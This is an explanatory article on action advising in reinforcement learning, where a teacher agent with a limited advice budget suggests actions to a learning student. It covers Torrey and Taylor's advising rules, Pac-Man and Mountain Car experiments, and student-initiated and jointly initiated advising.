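# Action advising in reinforcement learning when the teacher can give only a limited amount of advice

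## Teachers, students and the advice budget

Action advising is a way of speeding up reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. A teacher that already knows the task watches the learning program, called the student, and sometimes suggests its next action. The teacher may be another program or a person. In most of this research, the teacher can make only a fixed number of suggestions, called the advice budget, and the main question is when to make them.

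The idea goes back to the early 1990s. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) gave it the form that most later work has kept. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it. Its teacher is a language model that returns one permitted action per request, and the requests stop when a counter reaches zero.

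### Reinforcement learning in a small game

A simple game takes place in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. A counter starts on square 3, and the player moves it one square left or right each turn. The game ends when the counter reaches square 5, which earns 10 points, or square 1, which earns nothing. A reinforcement learning agent starts out knowing none of this.

At every step the agent observes the state (here, the square the counter is on), takes an action (left or right), receives a reward (10 or 0) and moves to a new state. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means improving the policy until it earns as much reward as possible over the long run.

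Most students in this literature learn by way of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total reward still to come if the agent takes that action there. Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones: a discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks them for each step of delay. After every move the agent corrects its estimate. One common rule for doing so is Sarsa, which da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017), in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give as

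Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here R is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent takes next, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. The counter is on square 3, where the student's Q-value for "right" is 2. The student moves right, receives no reward, and chooses "right" again on square 4, where its Q-value is 6. The bracket comes to 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4. Multiplying by α gives 1.7, so the new Q-value for "right" on square 3 is 3.7. The estimate rises even without a reward because the student's next action has a high Q-value. Over many episodes, these updates spread the value of the exit back along the corridor. Q-learning, the other rule that appears often in these experiments, differs only in using the highest Q-value in the next state, whatever the agent goes on to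 do there.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value could settle early on poor actions and never find better ones, so it has to explore. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Torrey and Taylor set ε to 0.05.

The corridor needs only six Q-values, two for each square where the game continues, so a table can hold them. Pac-Man, the arcade game used in many of the early experiments, has far too many states for a table. There the agent describes each state by a few features, such as the distance to the nearest food pellet, and computes a Q-value as a weighted sum of them. The agent learns by adjusting the weights. Because many states share the same weights, one experience also changes the agent's estimates for states it has never visited.

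### What happens to a piece of advice

Suppose the teacher suggests "right" on square 4. The student moves right, observes the reward and updates its Q-value by the rule above. As Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) explain in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, the student treats the advised action like any other action it might have chosen and learns from it with the same algorithm. The student does not record that the action came from an expert, and its estimate of the action's value rises only if the reward, or the value of the next state, supports the advice. Torrey and Taylor accurately call advice "a particularly lucky form of exploration". A random exploratory move in the corridor is correct half the time, but in a game with more actions and longer chains of correct moves, a student exploring at random may take thousands of steps to find what a competent teacher can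 point out at once.

This modest role also makes the method easy to use with different kinds of teachers and students. A student that copied its teacher's Q-values would need access to the teacher's internals and a matching design. Torrey and Taylor note that learning from a teacher's recorded experience requires both agents to represent states identically. For advice, the two must share a set of actions, but the teacher may use a different learning algorithm and different features, and it may be a person. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists a communication protocol as another requirement. The teacher must also see the student's situation in terms it can understand. This takes no effort in a computer game, but it could take most of the effort for two robots with different sensors.

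How much a student gains from advice also depends on its initial Q-values. Suppose two new students enter the corridor. The first starts with every Q-value at 0, which is pessimistic because no outcome can be worse than 0. The teacher advises "right" on square 4, the student collects 10 points, and its Q-value for "right" rises to 5 while "left" stays at 0. On its next visit to the square, the student will choose "right" without advice. The second student starts with every Q-value at 20, which is optimistic because the game never gives more than 10 points. After the same advice and reward, its Q-value for "right" falls to 15 while "left" stays at 20, so it goes left on its next visit. This lowers "left" only to 19, and the student still prefers the wrong move.

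Optimistic initial values are an accepted way to make an agent try every action, but they also make the student put off repeating the actions the teacher has recommended. Torrey and Taylor found that students with pessimistic initial values benefited much more from advice, and used such values throughout their 2013 experiments. Their results therefore come from students set up in a way that lets advice work.

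### The budget and the reasons for it

Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) formalize the problem in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The student faces a task with states, actions, rewards and a discount factor. The teacher faces a second task, teaching the student with a finite advice budget B. While b, the budget remaining at a given step, is above zero, the teacher can either advise an action a or stay silent, written ⊥. Once b reaches zero, the teacher can only stay silent. A teaching policy chooses between these options using whatever the teacher can observe of the student (its state, reward and action), the remaining budget and the teacher's own Q-values. Fachantidis and colleagues assume that the student always follows the advice.

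Most teachers advise the action to which they assign the highest Q-value, so the remaining question is when to advise. Advice given now uses up budget that the student might need more later. Torrey and Taylor doubted that anyone could calculate the best schedule except in the simplest problems. One difficulty, as Fachantidis and colleagues explain, is that the student changes as it learns, so its current behaviour in a given state is a poor guide to its later behaviour there. For this reason, the evidence on advice budgets is almost all experimental.

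Two advice budgets of the same size can allow different amounts of advice, depending on the period they cover. Torrey and Taylor's budget covers all of training. In the 2026 experiments with a language model, which use tasks from BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, the budget resets to 60 at the start of every episode.

Torrey and Taylor limited advice mainly because human students have limited patience. They hoped that trained agents would one day teach people to play computer games, and a player would not put up with a hint at every step. Later authors kept the limit but justified it by the constraints on human teachers. Da Silva and colleagues cite teachers' limited availability and attention, along with the resources used by communication between machines. If the aim is to save the teacher's time, however, counting suggestions is only a partial measure, since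 a teacher who gives advice in ten states may have watched a thousand. Amir and colleagues counted that attention separately.

Another reason to limit advice, even if the teacher could give any amount, is that too much might harm the student. Da Silva and colleagues report that Jeffery Clouse reached this conclusion in his early work on the subject, and Torrey and Taylor thought it a danger when teacher and student differ greatly. Fachantidis and colleagues describe one way this could happen. An action may be excellent as the first step of the teacher's plan but useless to a student who cannot carry out the rest. When advice leaves a student worse off than if it had learned alone, the result is called negative transfer. In 2013 this was still mostly a concern, since none of Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man teachers harmed a student, even when teacher and student used different features. A budget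 offers only crude protection, because it limits the amount of bad advice but doesn't improve its quality.

### How experimenters measure the gain

A student's score during training can overstate its ability, because the teacher may be choosing some of its moves. Experimenters therefore pause training at intervals and test the student alone. Amir and colleagues paused after every 100 games and averaged the student's score over 30 evaluation episodes, in which it received no advice, did not explore and did not update its Q-values. Because chance strongly affects any single run, they repeated the whole procedure 30 times and averaged the results into a learning curve of score against training time.

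The two properties of the learning curve that matter are final performance, the level at which the curve flattens out, and learning speed, how quickly it reaches that level. Learning speed is usually measured by the area under the curve. Suppose an unadvised student scores 10, 20, 30 and 30 on four successive tests, and an advised student scores 20, 30, 30 and 30. Both finish at 30, but the areas, taken here as simple sums, are 90 and 110. The difference of 20 is the benefit of the advice.

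Torrey and Taylor expected advice to change how fast a student learns but not its final level, because a student that keeps practising should eventually reach whatever level its own design permits. Most claims of success in this field are therefore about speed. When comparing papers, a percentage gain in area means little unless one also knows how long each experiment ran. If the two students above took forty more tests and both scored 30 on every one, the advised student's lead would still be 20 points, but it would shrink from 22 percent of the other's total to under 2 percent.

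### From Clouse's thesis to the outline of 2012

Before advice budgets were introduced, the teacher could step in at will. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) gave a person a simple interface for supplying an action whenever he or she thought it necessary, and the learner otherwise followed its own policy. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) criticize methods of this type for having no rule about the best moment to help and for requiring someone to watch constantly.

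In his doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, Clouse (1996) had the student decide when to ask for advice. The teacher was now a program, which Nunes and Oliveira (2002), in *On Learning by Exchanging Advice*, describe as an expert and da Silva and colleagues describe as only moderately skilled. The student compared its highest and lowest Q-values in the current state and asked for help when the gap fell below a threshold. In the corridor, a student with Q-values of 5 and 0 on square 4 clearly prefers one action and would not ask, whereas one with 0.3 and 0 would. The rule takes little computation, and nobody has to monitor the student. However, a small gap can mean either that the student has not yet learned which action is better or that the choice makes no difference in that state, in which case the advice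 is wasted.

Sixteen years later Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, a two-page outline, handed the decision back to the teacher and this time gave it a rule. They started from an existing method in which the teacher advises with a probability ψ that fades as training goes on, the same in every state. Their own version varied the probability by state according to experience. Let c_t be the number of times the teacher has made a non-zero update to its Q-values in a state, and c_s the same count for the student. The teacher is silent if c_t is zero. Otherwise it advises with probability

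p(s) = min( 1 − c_s / (c_t + d), ψ )

where d is a delay that keeps the advice coming for longer. With d at zero, a teacher that has made 40 updates in a state where the student has made 10 would advise three times out of four, unless ψ is lower. When the student's count catches up, the advice stops.

Torrey and Taylor used half-trained teachers, whose training stopped after 20 episodes, and averaged their results over 100 teacher-student pairs. They tested both rules in a 20-by-20 maze taken from Clouse's work and in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the maze, both rules sped up learning about equally, but the state-by-state rule used roughly a hundredth of the advice. In Mountain Car, it also produced faster learning than the other rule, and the difference was statistically significant. Their explanation was that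 the maze has no critical decision points, so a teacher loses little there by advising indiscriminately, while Mountain Car may have some.

The maze result matters more for later work because it implies that about 99 in every 100 suggestions under the older rule did not help the student. Yet the outline set no limit on advice. The formula determined the total, and Torrey and Taylor left it to future work to weigh the burden of communication against the expected gain. The formula also relied on the student's own count of updates, which an outside teacher could at best estimate. Their paper the following year dropped both the count and the fading probability, and gave the teacher a fixed number of suggestions to distribute as well as it could.

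## When the teacher chooses: the Pac-Man and Mountain Car experiments of 2013

In the 2013 experiments, the teacher has finished learning and has a fixed policy π. It sees every state s the student enters, and when it advises, it suggests π(s), the action it would take there. Torrey and Taylor fixed the number of suggestions at n and compared four rules for choosing the states in which to make them.

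### Four rules for spending the budget

Under early advising, the teacher advises in each of the first n states the student meets, then stops. Torrey and Taylor used this rule as their baseline, because a beginner knows least at the start. *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014) added a variant called alternate advising, in which the teacher advises only at every m-th step. The same budget then lasts m times as long, and the student can explore between suggestions.

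Importance advising starts from the observation that games have calm moments and tense ones. Sometimes a single wrong move loses the game, and at other times any move will do. The teacher measures the difference with its own Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are both taken over the actions available in state s. The teacher advises if I(s) reaches a threshold t and some budget remains. If t is zero, every state qualifies and the rule becomes early advising. Clouse's student measured the same gap in its own Q-values, but a small gap is much better evidence that the choice of action does not matter when the Q-values come from a trained teacher. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still describes early and importance advising in this form.

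Mistake correcting also requires the student to announce its intended action before each move. The teacher advises only if that action differs from π(s) and I(s) is at least t, so a threshold of zero means correcting every mistake, however trivial. Torrey and Taylor treated mistake correcting as an upper bound on what a teacher could achieve, since it needs an extra channel of communication that many students would not have.

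In predictive advising, the teacher predicts the student's action instead of having the student announce it. The teacher records each state the student enters and the action it takes there. After every episode, the teacher trains a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on that episode's records. In the next episode, the classifier predicts the student's action, and the teacher proceeds as in mistake correcting. Training took about a second, which would go unnoticed between games but could disrupt a game in progress.

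### Three states and two pieces of advice

Suppose a Pac-Man teacher has a budget of 2 and a threshold of 200, and the student meets these three invented states in order:

| State | Teacher's Q-values | I(s) | Student intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: empty corridor | up 300, down 290 | 10 | down (a mistake) |
| B: ghost close below | up 400, down 100 | 300 | up (correct) |
| C: valuable pellet above | up 500, down 250 | 250 | down (a mistake) |

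With early advising, the teacher advises in A and B. The advice in A is worth 10 points to the student by the teacher's estimates. The advice in B changes nothing, because the student was going up anyway. This uses up the budget, so the student gets no advice in C, goes down, and misses out on 250 points.

A teacher using importance advising stays silent in A and advises in B and C. It wastes one suggestion in B but prevents the larger mistake in C. A teacher using mistake correcting advises only in C and saves its other suggestion for later. With a threshold of zero, it would also have corrected the mistake in A, gaining 10 points and using up its budget.

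How well predictive advising works depends on the classifier. If every guess is correct, the teacher acts exactly as it would under mistake correcting. If the classifier wrongly predicts "down" in B, the teacher wastes a suggestion, as it would under importance advising. Wrongly predicting "up" in C is worse, because the teacher then stays silent in a state where importance advising would have helped. Poor predictions can therefore make predictive advising less useful than the simpler importance advising.

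### The games, the students and the budgets

Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating food pellets worth 10 points each and avoiding four ghosts, which chase him 80 percent of the time and otherwise move at random. A few power pellets are worth 50 points each and let him eat ghosts for a short time, earning 200 points per ghost. The game ends when a ghost catches him or after 2,000 steps. Random play earns about 250 points on average, and a perfect game would earn 5,600.

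Torrey and Taylor built two kinds of Pac-Man student. One describes the game by 16 features that count objects at various distances, and its scores level off at about 2,600. The other uses 7 carefully engineered features, learns to catch more ghosts, and levels off at about 3,800.

In Mountain Car, the agent can accelerate forwards or backwards, or coast. It loses a point at every step until it leaves the valley or reaches the 500-step limit, and a well-trained agent scores about −150. The students represented the car's position and speed with overlapping grids. Students with coarse grids needed about 100 episodes to learn the task, and those with fine grids needed about 300.

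The advice budgets were small. A Pac-Man teacher could make 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played episode. Taylor and colleagues estimate that a student without advice needs between 400 and 800 episodes to learn the game. A Mountain Car teacher could make 100 suggestions, also fewer than the number of steps in one good episode.

To find teachers, Torrey and Taylor trained agents with every combination of learning algorithm and features and kept the best performer of each kind. Each learning curve is an average over at least 30 separate students. They compared the areas under the curves with t-tests and judged significance at the 95 percent level.

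### What the students gained in Pac-Man

In the simplest comparison, teacher and student both learned with Sarsa and used the same features. For the 16-feature student, early advising was significantly better than no advice, importance advising was better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better still. The difference between predictive advising and mistake correcting was within the noise.

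For the 7-feature student, by contrast, early advising produced no significant gain over learning alone, but the same budget of 1,000 suggestions helped when the teacher saved some for later. Mistake correcting again beat importance advising, and predictive advising came between them.

The best timing also differed. Teachers of 16-feature students did best by giving most of their advice within the first 10 episodes. For a 7-feature student with a matching teacher, the best settings spread the advice over 20 episodes under importance advising, 100 under mistake correcting and 60 under predictive advising. Torrey and Taylor explain that the 16-feature student has a simpler policy to learn and benefits from almost any schedule. The 7-feature student probably picks up the basics quickly, so most early advice repeats what it would soon have learned by itself.

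These patterns largely held when the learning algorithm changed. When one agent used Sarsa and the other Q-learning, the student's algorithm mattered more than the teacher's, and Sarsa students gained more than Q-learning students. Torrey and Taylor suggest that this is because the student treats advice as exploration, and Sarsa's updates take exploratory moves into account more than Q-learning's do.

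### Why prediction worked in one game and not the other

Predictive advising did well in Pac-Man because the student's actions were easy to predict there. The classifier learned from 7 or 16 features for each possible move, and a single episode could supply up to 2,000 examples. When teacher and student used the same features, it predicted the student's action correctly 79 to 86 percent of the time. Walls also made prediction easier, since Pac-Man has only two possible moves in a plain stretch of corridor and a random guess would be right half the time.

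In Mountain Car, the grids turn position and speed into 1,024 or 2,048 features, and one episode yields only 150 to 500 examples. Accuracy ranged from 44 to 59 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing among three actions. Older episodes would provide more examples, but the student's behavior has changed since then. The student's occasional random moves add noise in both games.

Mismatched features can cause the same difficulty in Pac-Man. When a 7-feature teacher advised a 16-feature student, accuracy dropped to 61 percent and predictive advising fell slightly behind importance advising. The student chose its moves using information missing from the teacher's features.

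Accuracy alone does not determine how useful prediction is. In Pac-Man, predictive advising came closer to mistake correcting in the less accurate of the two matched pairs, at 79 percent against 86. A wrong prediction does little harm with a 16-feature student, because that student benefits from advice at almost any time. In Mountain Car, predictive advising with 52 percent accuracy was no better than giving no advice, but with 44 percent accuracy and a different pair of agents it equalled importance advising.

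The other rules ranked in roughly the same order in Mountain Car, with smaller differences. Importance advising and mistake correcting tended to do slightly better than early advising. Torrey and Taylor had expected little advantage, because the task is easier to learn alone and its states differ less in importance. *Teacher-Student Framework*, a follow-up in which the teacher learned when to advise, reports better results than these rules in the same task.

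### The threshold

The results for importance advising, mistake correcting and predictive advising all depend on t. For each teacher, Torrey and Taylor tried ten values of t, spaced evenly over the teacher's range of I(s), and reported the most effective one for each pair. In Pac-Man, the most effective values ranged from 20 to 250.

Tuning the thresholds may have favored early advising's rivals. Early advising has no threshold, so it had one attempt, while its rivals had ten. Importance advising with a threshold near zero is practically the same as early advising, so its best result from ten attempts was unlikely to be much worse than early advising's and would tend to be somewhat better by chance alone. Torrey and Taylor describe no fresh runs to confirm the best thresholds. The comparison between mistake correcting and importance advising is safer because both were tuned.

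The search for the right threshold also requires a lot of training. If each of the ten values had the usual 30 trials, deciding where to place 1,000 suggestions took 300 complete training runs for one pair of agents. That is practical for a programmer with a fast simulator but not for a person teaching one robot, because the robot would learn the task many times over before the search found the right threshold.

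A threshold borrowed from another pair of agents can also fail badly. Taylor and colleagues tested importance advising on a 16-feature Q-learning student with thresholds of 100 and 250. At 250, so few states qualified for advice that the student did little better than one learning alone. Yet in 2013, 250 had been the best value for a 16-feature teacher with a 7-feature student. Setting the threshold too low is less harmful, because the teacher then uses up its budget early and the student still gets whatever benefit early advising would have provided.

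Fachantidis and colleagues add that even a tuned fixed threshold can mistime the advice. The teacher advises in every state that meets the threshold, no matter how much of its budget remains, so it may use up the budget on early states that barely qualify and have nothing left for far more important ones later.

### Two later runs of the same game

Two groups repeated the comparison in the same version of Pac-Man. Fachantidis and colleagues, including Taylor, used a 7-feature Q-learning teacher and Sarsa students of both kinds, again with tuned thresholds. The table shows each student's average score over 1,000 training episodes and the episode by which the budget ran out.

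| Rule | 16-feature student | Budget gone by | 7-feature student | Budget gone by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,485 | – | 3,080 | – |
| Early advising | 1,910 | episode 2 | 3,113 | episode 2 |
| Importance advising | 2,027 | episode 10 | 3,162 | episode 30 |
| Mistake correcting | 2,086 | episode 20 | 3,430 | episode 240 |

Mistake correcting raised the 16-feature student's average by 601 points and early advising raised it by 425, so for this student getting advice at all mattered more than getting it at the right time. The 7-feature student gained 350 points from mistake correcting but only 33 from early advising. For this student, mistake correcting was significantly better than every other rule, while importance advising was not significantly better than no advice.

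Amir and colleagues used only the 7-feature student, which first trained alone for 100 episodes. They also tested the two conditions of mistake correcting separately. One teacher corrected every mistake regardless of importance, another advised in every important state regardless of the student's intention, and a third corrected mistakes only in important states, with a threshold of 200. After 200 episodes with the teacher, students of the third teacher averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule. All the rules beat learning alone, but no other pair of rules differed significantly, including importance advising and early advising.

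The advantage of mistake correcting has held up in both repetitions. The advantage of importance advising over early advising has held up less well. Fachantidis and colleagues found it for the 16-feature student, but Amir and colleagues found no significant difference for the 7-feature student, although Torrey and Taylor had reported one. The head start given to Amir and colleagues' students may partly explain this. The result also suggests that identifying important states is of limited use to a teacher that cannot detect whether the student already handles them.

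### What the importance formula leaves out

The formula depends on only two Q-values, the highest and the lowest. Suppose the highest is 100 and the lowest is 0. The state may have one terrible move among several good ones, or one good move among several terrible ones, and I(s) is 100 in both cases. Taylor and colleagues raised this objection in 2014 and proposed two replacements that use every action's Q-value. With |A| the number of actions and Q̄(s) the mean of their Q-values, the variance measure is

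I_V(s) = (1/|A|) Σ (Q(s, a) − Q̄(s))²

and the absolute-deviation measure is

I_D(s) = (1/|A|) Σ |Q(s, a) − Q̄(s)|

Squaring gives extra weight to extreme values and makes a suitable threshold harder to find, so they also offered the absolute deviation. They tried both on the 16-feature Q-learning student, with thresholds of 9,000 for the variance and 60 for the absolute deviation. Neither differed significantly from the original formula with a threshold of 100. In their StarCraft experiments, the variance also brought no significant gain over the range.

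A small calculation suggests one reason. Each row below is an invented state with four possible moves:

| Q-values | Range | Variance | Absolute deviation | Highest minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0 | 100 | 1,875 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 100, 60, 40, 0 | 100 | 1,300 | 30 | 50 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 1,875 | 37.5 | 75 |

The new measures separate the middle state from the other two, but they give the same score to the state with one bad move and the state with one good move, even though a student moving at random would go wrong one time in four in the top state and three times in four in the bottom one. The last column, the average loss from a random move, is different for these two states. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) mentions this measure among the existing alternatives to the range.

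The variance can also understate a state's importance when there are many actions. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road. Most small changes of speed or steering make no difference there, so the variance is low even if some rare action would be disastrous. With twenty actions, nineteen worth 100 and one worth 0, the variance is 475, about a quarter of its value in the four-move case, while the range is still 100. The paper suggests weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it. Importance would then fall as a student learned to avoid the disastrous action. Without this adjustment, the original formula amounts to assuming that the student will always choose the worst action, as Fachantidis and colleagues point out.

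None of these comparisons tests whether I(s) corresponds to the damage a mistake would do. Grushin and colleagues measured that damage directly, though their aim was to supervise trained agents. They took agents that had learned the Atari games Pong and Beamrider, replaced a few consecutive actions with random ones, and replayed the game many times to find the average loss. They compared this loss with the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values or, for agents that output probabilities, between the logarithms of the highest and lowest probabilities.

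They found a "noisy, weak relationship". Random moves did the agent almost no harm at many moments with a large gap, but a lot of harm at some moments with a small one. One Pong agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, yet its gaps still understated the danger across a range of middling values. A strong player can therefore be unreliable at judging which moments matter, and choosing teachers by their scores, as Torrey and Taylor did, does not prevent this.

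A weak signal can still be useful. Grushin and colleagues used the gap to estimate how many random moves the agent could safely make at each moment, and in Beamrider the 5 percent of moments with the lowest estimates contained 47 percent of one agent's losses. The signal's usefulness to a teacher also depends on the task. Amir and colleagues expect importance to be a poor guide where the agent can undo most of its mistakes, such as when a robot mapping unknown territory can reverse any step.

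### The need for announced actions

Mistake correcting, the most effective of the four rules, is also the hardest to use outside a simulation, because the student must announce its action before every move. In the 2013 experiments, the best mistake-correcting schedule for the 7-feature student lasted 100 episodes of up to 2,000 steps each, so the student could make as many as 200,000 announcements to receive 1,000 corrections. That is a minor burden for two programs on one computer, but between a robot and a distant teacher, the announcements could require far more communication than the advice itself.

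The rule does not work with a human student. Fachantidis and colleagues object that nobody could expect a person playing a computer game to declare each move in advance. The natural substitute would be for the teaching program to predict the moves, provided it can model the player from a few recent games.

A student can easily announce its moves to a human teacher, and Amir and colleagues found that sharing them significantly improved learning under the rules they compared. If the student cannot announce its moves, having the teacher predict them is a doubtful replacement. Amir and colleagues left predictive advising out of their study because they did not want to assume that a person would build a model of the student's behaviour while watching it, and because prediction depends heavily on the number of available actions. Without announcements or predictions, the human teacher can still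 use importance advising, but it was less reliable in Pac-Man and requires the teacher to judge every state the student enters until the budget runs out.

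## When the student asks first: counting the teacher's attention

The teachers in the 2013 work watched every state until they had used up their advice, so giving even a small amount of advice could mean watching tens of thousands of states. Amir and colleagues argued that few human teachers could work this way. Constant monitoring is tiring, people's attention wanders, and an automated system that someone must watch all the time saves that person little effort. Even when the teacher is a program, sending it every state can require too much communication. They therefore counted the teacher's attention separately from advice, and let the student decide when the teacher should look.

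### Two measures of attention

The simpler measure of the teacher's attention is the number of states it examines, whether or not it then gives advice. The other is the length of the teaching period, which ends at the last state the teacher has to examine. Amir and colleagues fixed only the advice budget and reported both measures as results, because which one matters depends on the setting.

The first example is a person helping a self-driving car to improve. The person sits in the car on every journey anyway, so it doesn't matter whether the teaching lasts a week or a year. Looking up from a book to check the car's next move takes effort, and taking the wheel takes more. The aim is therefore to reduce the number of states the person examines and the number of times they intervene. The second example is an expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot. The expert has set the time aside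 and will watch the robot throughout, so shortening the teaching period matters more than allowing a few moments of rest within it.

A teacher that gives advice selectively makes its budget last longer, so it usually has to watch the student for longer too. When Amir and colleagues had the teacher correct every mistake, the budget lasted 10 episodes, compared with 90 when it corrected mistakes only in important states. The second rule, called mistake correcting, was the most effective in Pac-Man, but it also required the most attention from the teacher.

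### Three reasons to ask

Amir and colleagues gave the student three alternative rules for deciding when to call the teacher. Under Ask Important, the student applies the importance formula to its own Q-values and asks when the result is large:

max Q_student(s, a) − min Q_student(s, a) > t_si

Ask Uncertain is the rule from Clouse's thesis. It uses the same gap, but the student asks when the gap is small:

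max Q_student(s, a) − min Q_student(s, a) < t_unc

Ask Unfamiliar ignores Q-values. The student remembers the states it has visited, each as a list of feature values, and finds the one most similar to its present state, its nearest neighbour NN(s). It asks when even that state is far away:

distance(s, NN(s)) > t_unf

The distance between the two lists is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The idea comes from earlier work by Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso on agents that request demonstrations. Amir and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment, setting them at 50 for Ask Important, 30 for Ask Uncertain and the average distance to the nearest neighbour for Ask Unfamiliar.

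The first two rules both use the gap between the student's Q-values in a state, but the student asks when the gap is large under Ask Important and when it is small under Ask Uncertain. A student with Q-values of 310 and 10 estimates that its choice of move matters a great deal, so it asks under Ask Important. If the values are 15 and 10, it has little basis for preferring one move, so it asks under Ask Uncertain. With a gap of 40, it would ask under neither rule.

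Both rules also depend on the student having learned something. If all its Q-values are still zero, the gap is zero in every state, so the student never asks under Ask Important and always asks under Ask Uncertain, which then amounts to early advising. The students in the main Pac-Man experiments avoided this problem because they trained alone for 100 episodes before receiving advice.

### What the student's rules cost and gained

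In the first comparison, the student's rule alone decided when the teacher examined a state. The student learned faster under all three rules than without advice, but mistake correcting beat the next best rule by almost 370 points. It took far more of the teacher's attention, though. The teacher examined 72,382 states on average under mistake correcting and 6,359 under Ask Unfamiliar, the most demanding of the student's rules. Every other rule also used up the budget in fewer than 40 episodes.

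The teacher chose better moments for advice because it knew the game. Amir and colleagues describe a moment when a ghost is near Pac-Man and a power pellet is within reach. A wrong move may end the game, while the right one leads to the pellet and a chance to eat the ghost. The teacher's Q-values reflect both outcomes. A student that has rarely eaten a ghost may not recognize that the position is important, and so may not ask for advice.

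Amir and colleagues do not state the size of the advice budget, but it cannot have been much larger than 6,359 suggestions, because under Ask Unfamiliar the teacher had made all its suggestions by the time it had examined that many states. They took the game's features and the learning settings from Torrey and Taylor, whose Pac-Man teachers had 1,000 suggestions, and a budget of that size would be consistent with this limit. If the budget was 1,000, a teacher using mistake correcting examined about 72 states for every suggestion.

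### Sharing the decision

The student's rules saved attention but chose poorly, and the teacher chose well but had to watch everything. Amir and colleagues combined them in what they call jointly initiated advising. With Ask Important on the student's side and mistake correcting on the teacher's, it works as follows:

1. The student enters a state and computes the gap between its own highest and lowest Q-values. If the gap is 50 or less, it acts alone and the teacher sees nothing.
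2. If the gap is above 50, the student calls the teacher and passes on the state and its intended action. This counts as one examined state.
3. The teacher computes the gap in its own Q-values. It advises only if that gap is above 200 and the student's intended action differs from its own choice. Otherwise it stays silent, and the call has used attention but no budget.
4. Once it has given advice, the teacher goes on watching the states that follow without being called. It continues to correct the student until the student is doing the right thing by itself, then looks away until the next call.
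5. When the budget is gone, the teacher stops watching altogether.

The teacher keeps watching in step 4 on the assumption that a teacher already following the game can easily judge whether the student needs more help, and that people lose time whenever they switch tasks. Adding this continued watching to the purely student-initiated rules made no significant difference.

Six invented states in a row show the procedure at work:

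| State | Student's gap | Teacher's gap | Student intends | Teacher examines? | Advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | a mistake | no | no |
| 2 | 80 | 30 | a mistake | yes, on call | no |
| 3 | 90 | 300 | a mistake | yes, on call | yes |
| 4 | 40 | 250 | a mistake | yes, still watching | yes |
| 5 | 45 | 260 | the right move | yes, still watching | no |
| 6 | 35 | 280 | a mistake | no | no |

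A teacher watching constantly would have examined all six states and corrected the mistakes in states 3, 4 and 6. The joint teacher examines four states and corrects two mistakes. The student asks for help unnecessarily in state 2, but the teacher checks before advising and so doesn't waste a suggestion. The student would not have asked in state 4, but the teacher is still watching after its advice in state 3 and corrects the mistake. The teacher misses the mistake in state 6 because it is no longer watching and the student, not knowing that the state is important, doesn't ask.

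### A smaller saving than the calls suggest

In Pac-Man, students taught with the joint procedure scored 18.5 points more on average than those taught with mistake correcting, a statistically significant difference that Amir and colleagues rightly call insubstantial. The teacher examined 64,711 states instead of 72,382, about 11 percent fewer.

That is a modest reduction, given that the student called the teacher in only about half of the states it met. The reduction was small because teaching lasted longer. Under the joint procedure, the teacher missed some mistakes it would otherwise have corrected, so it used its suggestions more slowly and the budget lasted 140 episodes. Dividing the totals by the number of episodes gives about 460 examined states per episode under the joint procedure and about 800 under mistake correcting. The teacher therefore examined over 40 percent fewer states per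 episode, but did so for over 50 percent more episodes.

The comparison uses a figure of 90 episodes for mistake correcting. The paper gives this figure in two passages but gives 50 where it compares the two procedures. The correct figure is almost certainly 90, because Amir and colleagues later put the difference between the procedures at 50 episodes, and 140 minus 90 is 50.

The joint procedure therefore brings a small benefit for the person in the self-driving car, but it is worse than constant watching for the expert visiting the laboratory, because the visit lasts 50% longer. Even the person in the car may not gain much. The experiment used a program as the teacher and counted every examined state equally, so one glance during a long rest counted the same as one more moment of continuous watching. But a person whom the student calls at every second move can hardly do anything else in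 between.

### Why some rules did worse than chance

Since the student called in about half of the states, the saving might have come from calling less often. Amir and colleagues tested this with a student that called at random, with probability 0.5 in every state, and a teacher that applied the same checks as before. The random caller learned significantly more slowly than the student using Ask Important, took up more of the teacher's attention and needed a longer teaching period. The student's judgement of importance therefore contained useful information, although it was inaccurate.

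Ask Uncertain and Ask Unfamiliar, however, did significantly worse than random calling when Amir and colleagues combined them with mistake correcting. Their students still learned somewhat faster than students without advice, but used more of the teacher's attention than the random caller did. This is because the teacher can ignore an unnecessary call after examining one state, but it cannot give advice when the student doesn't call. The student therefore has to call in as many of the important states as possible, even if it also makes many unnecessary calls.

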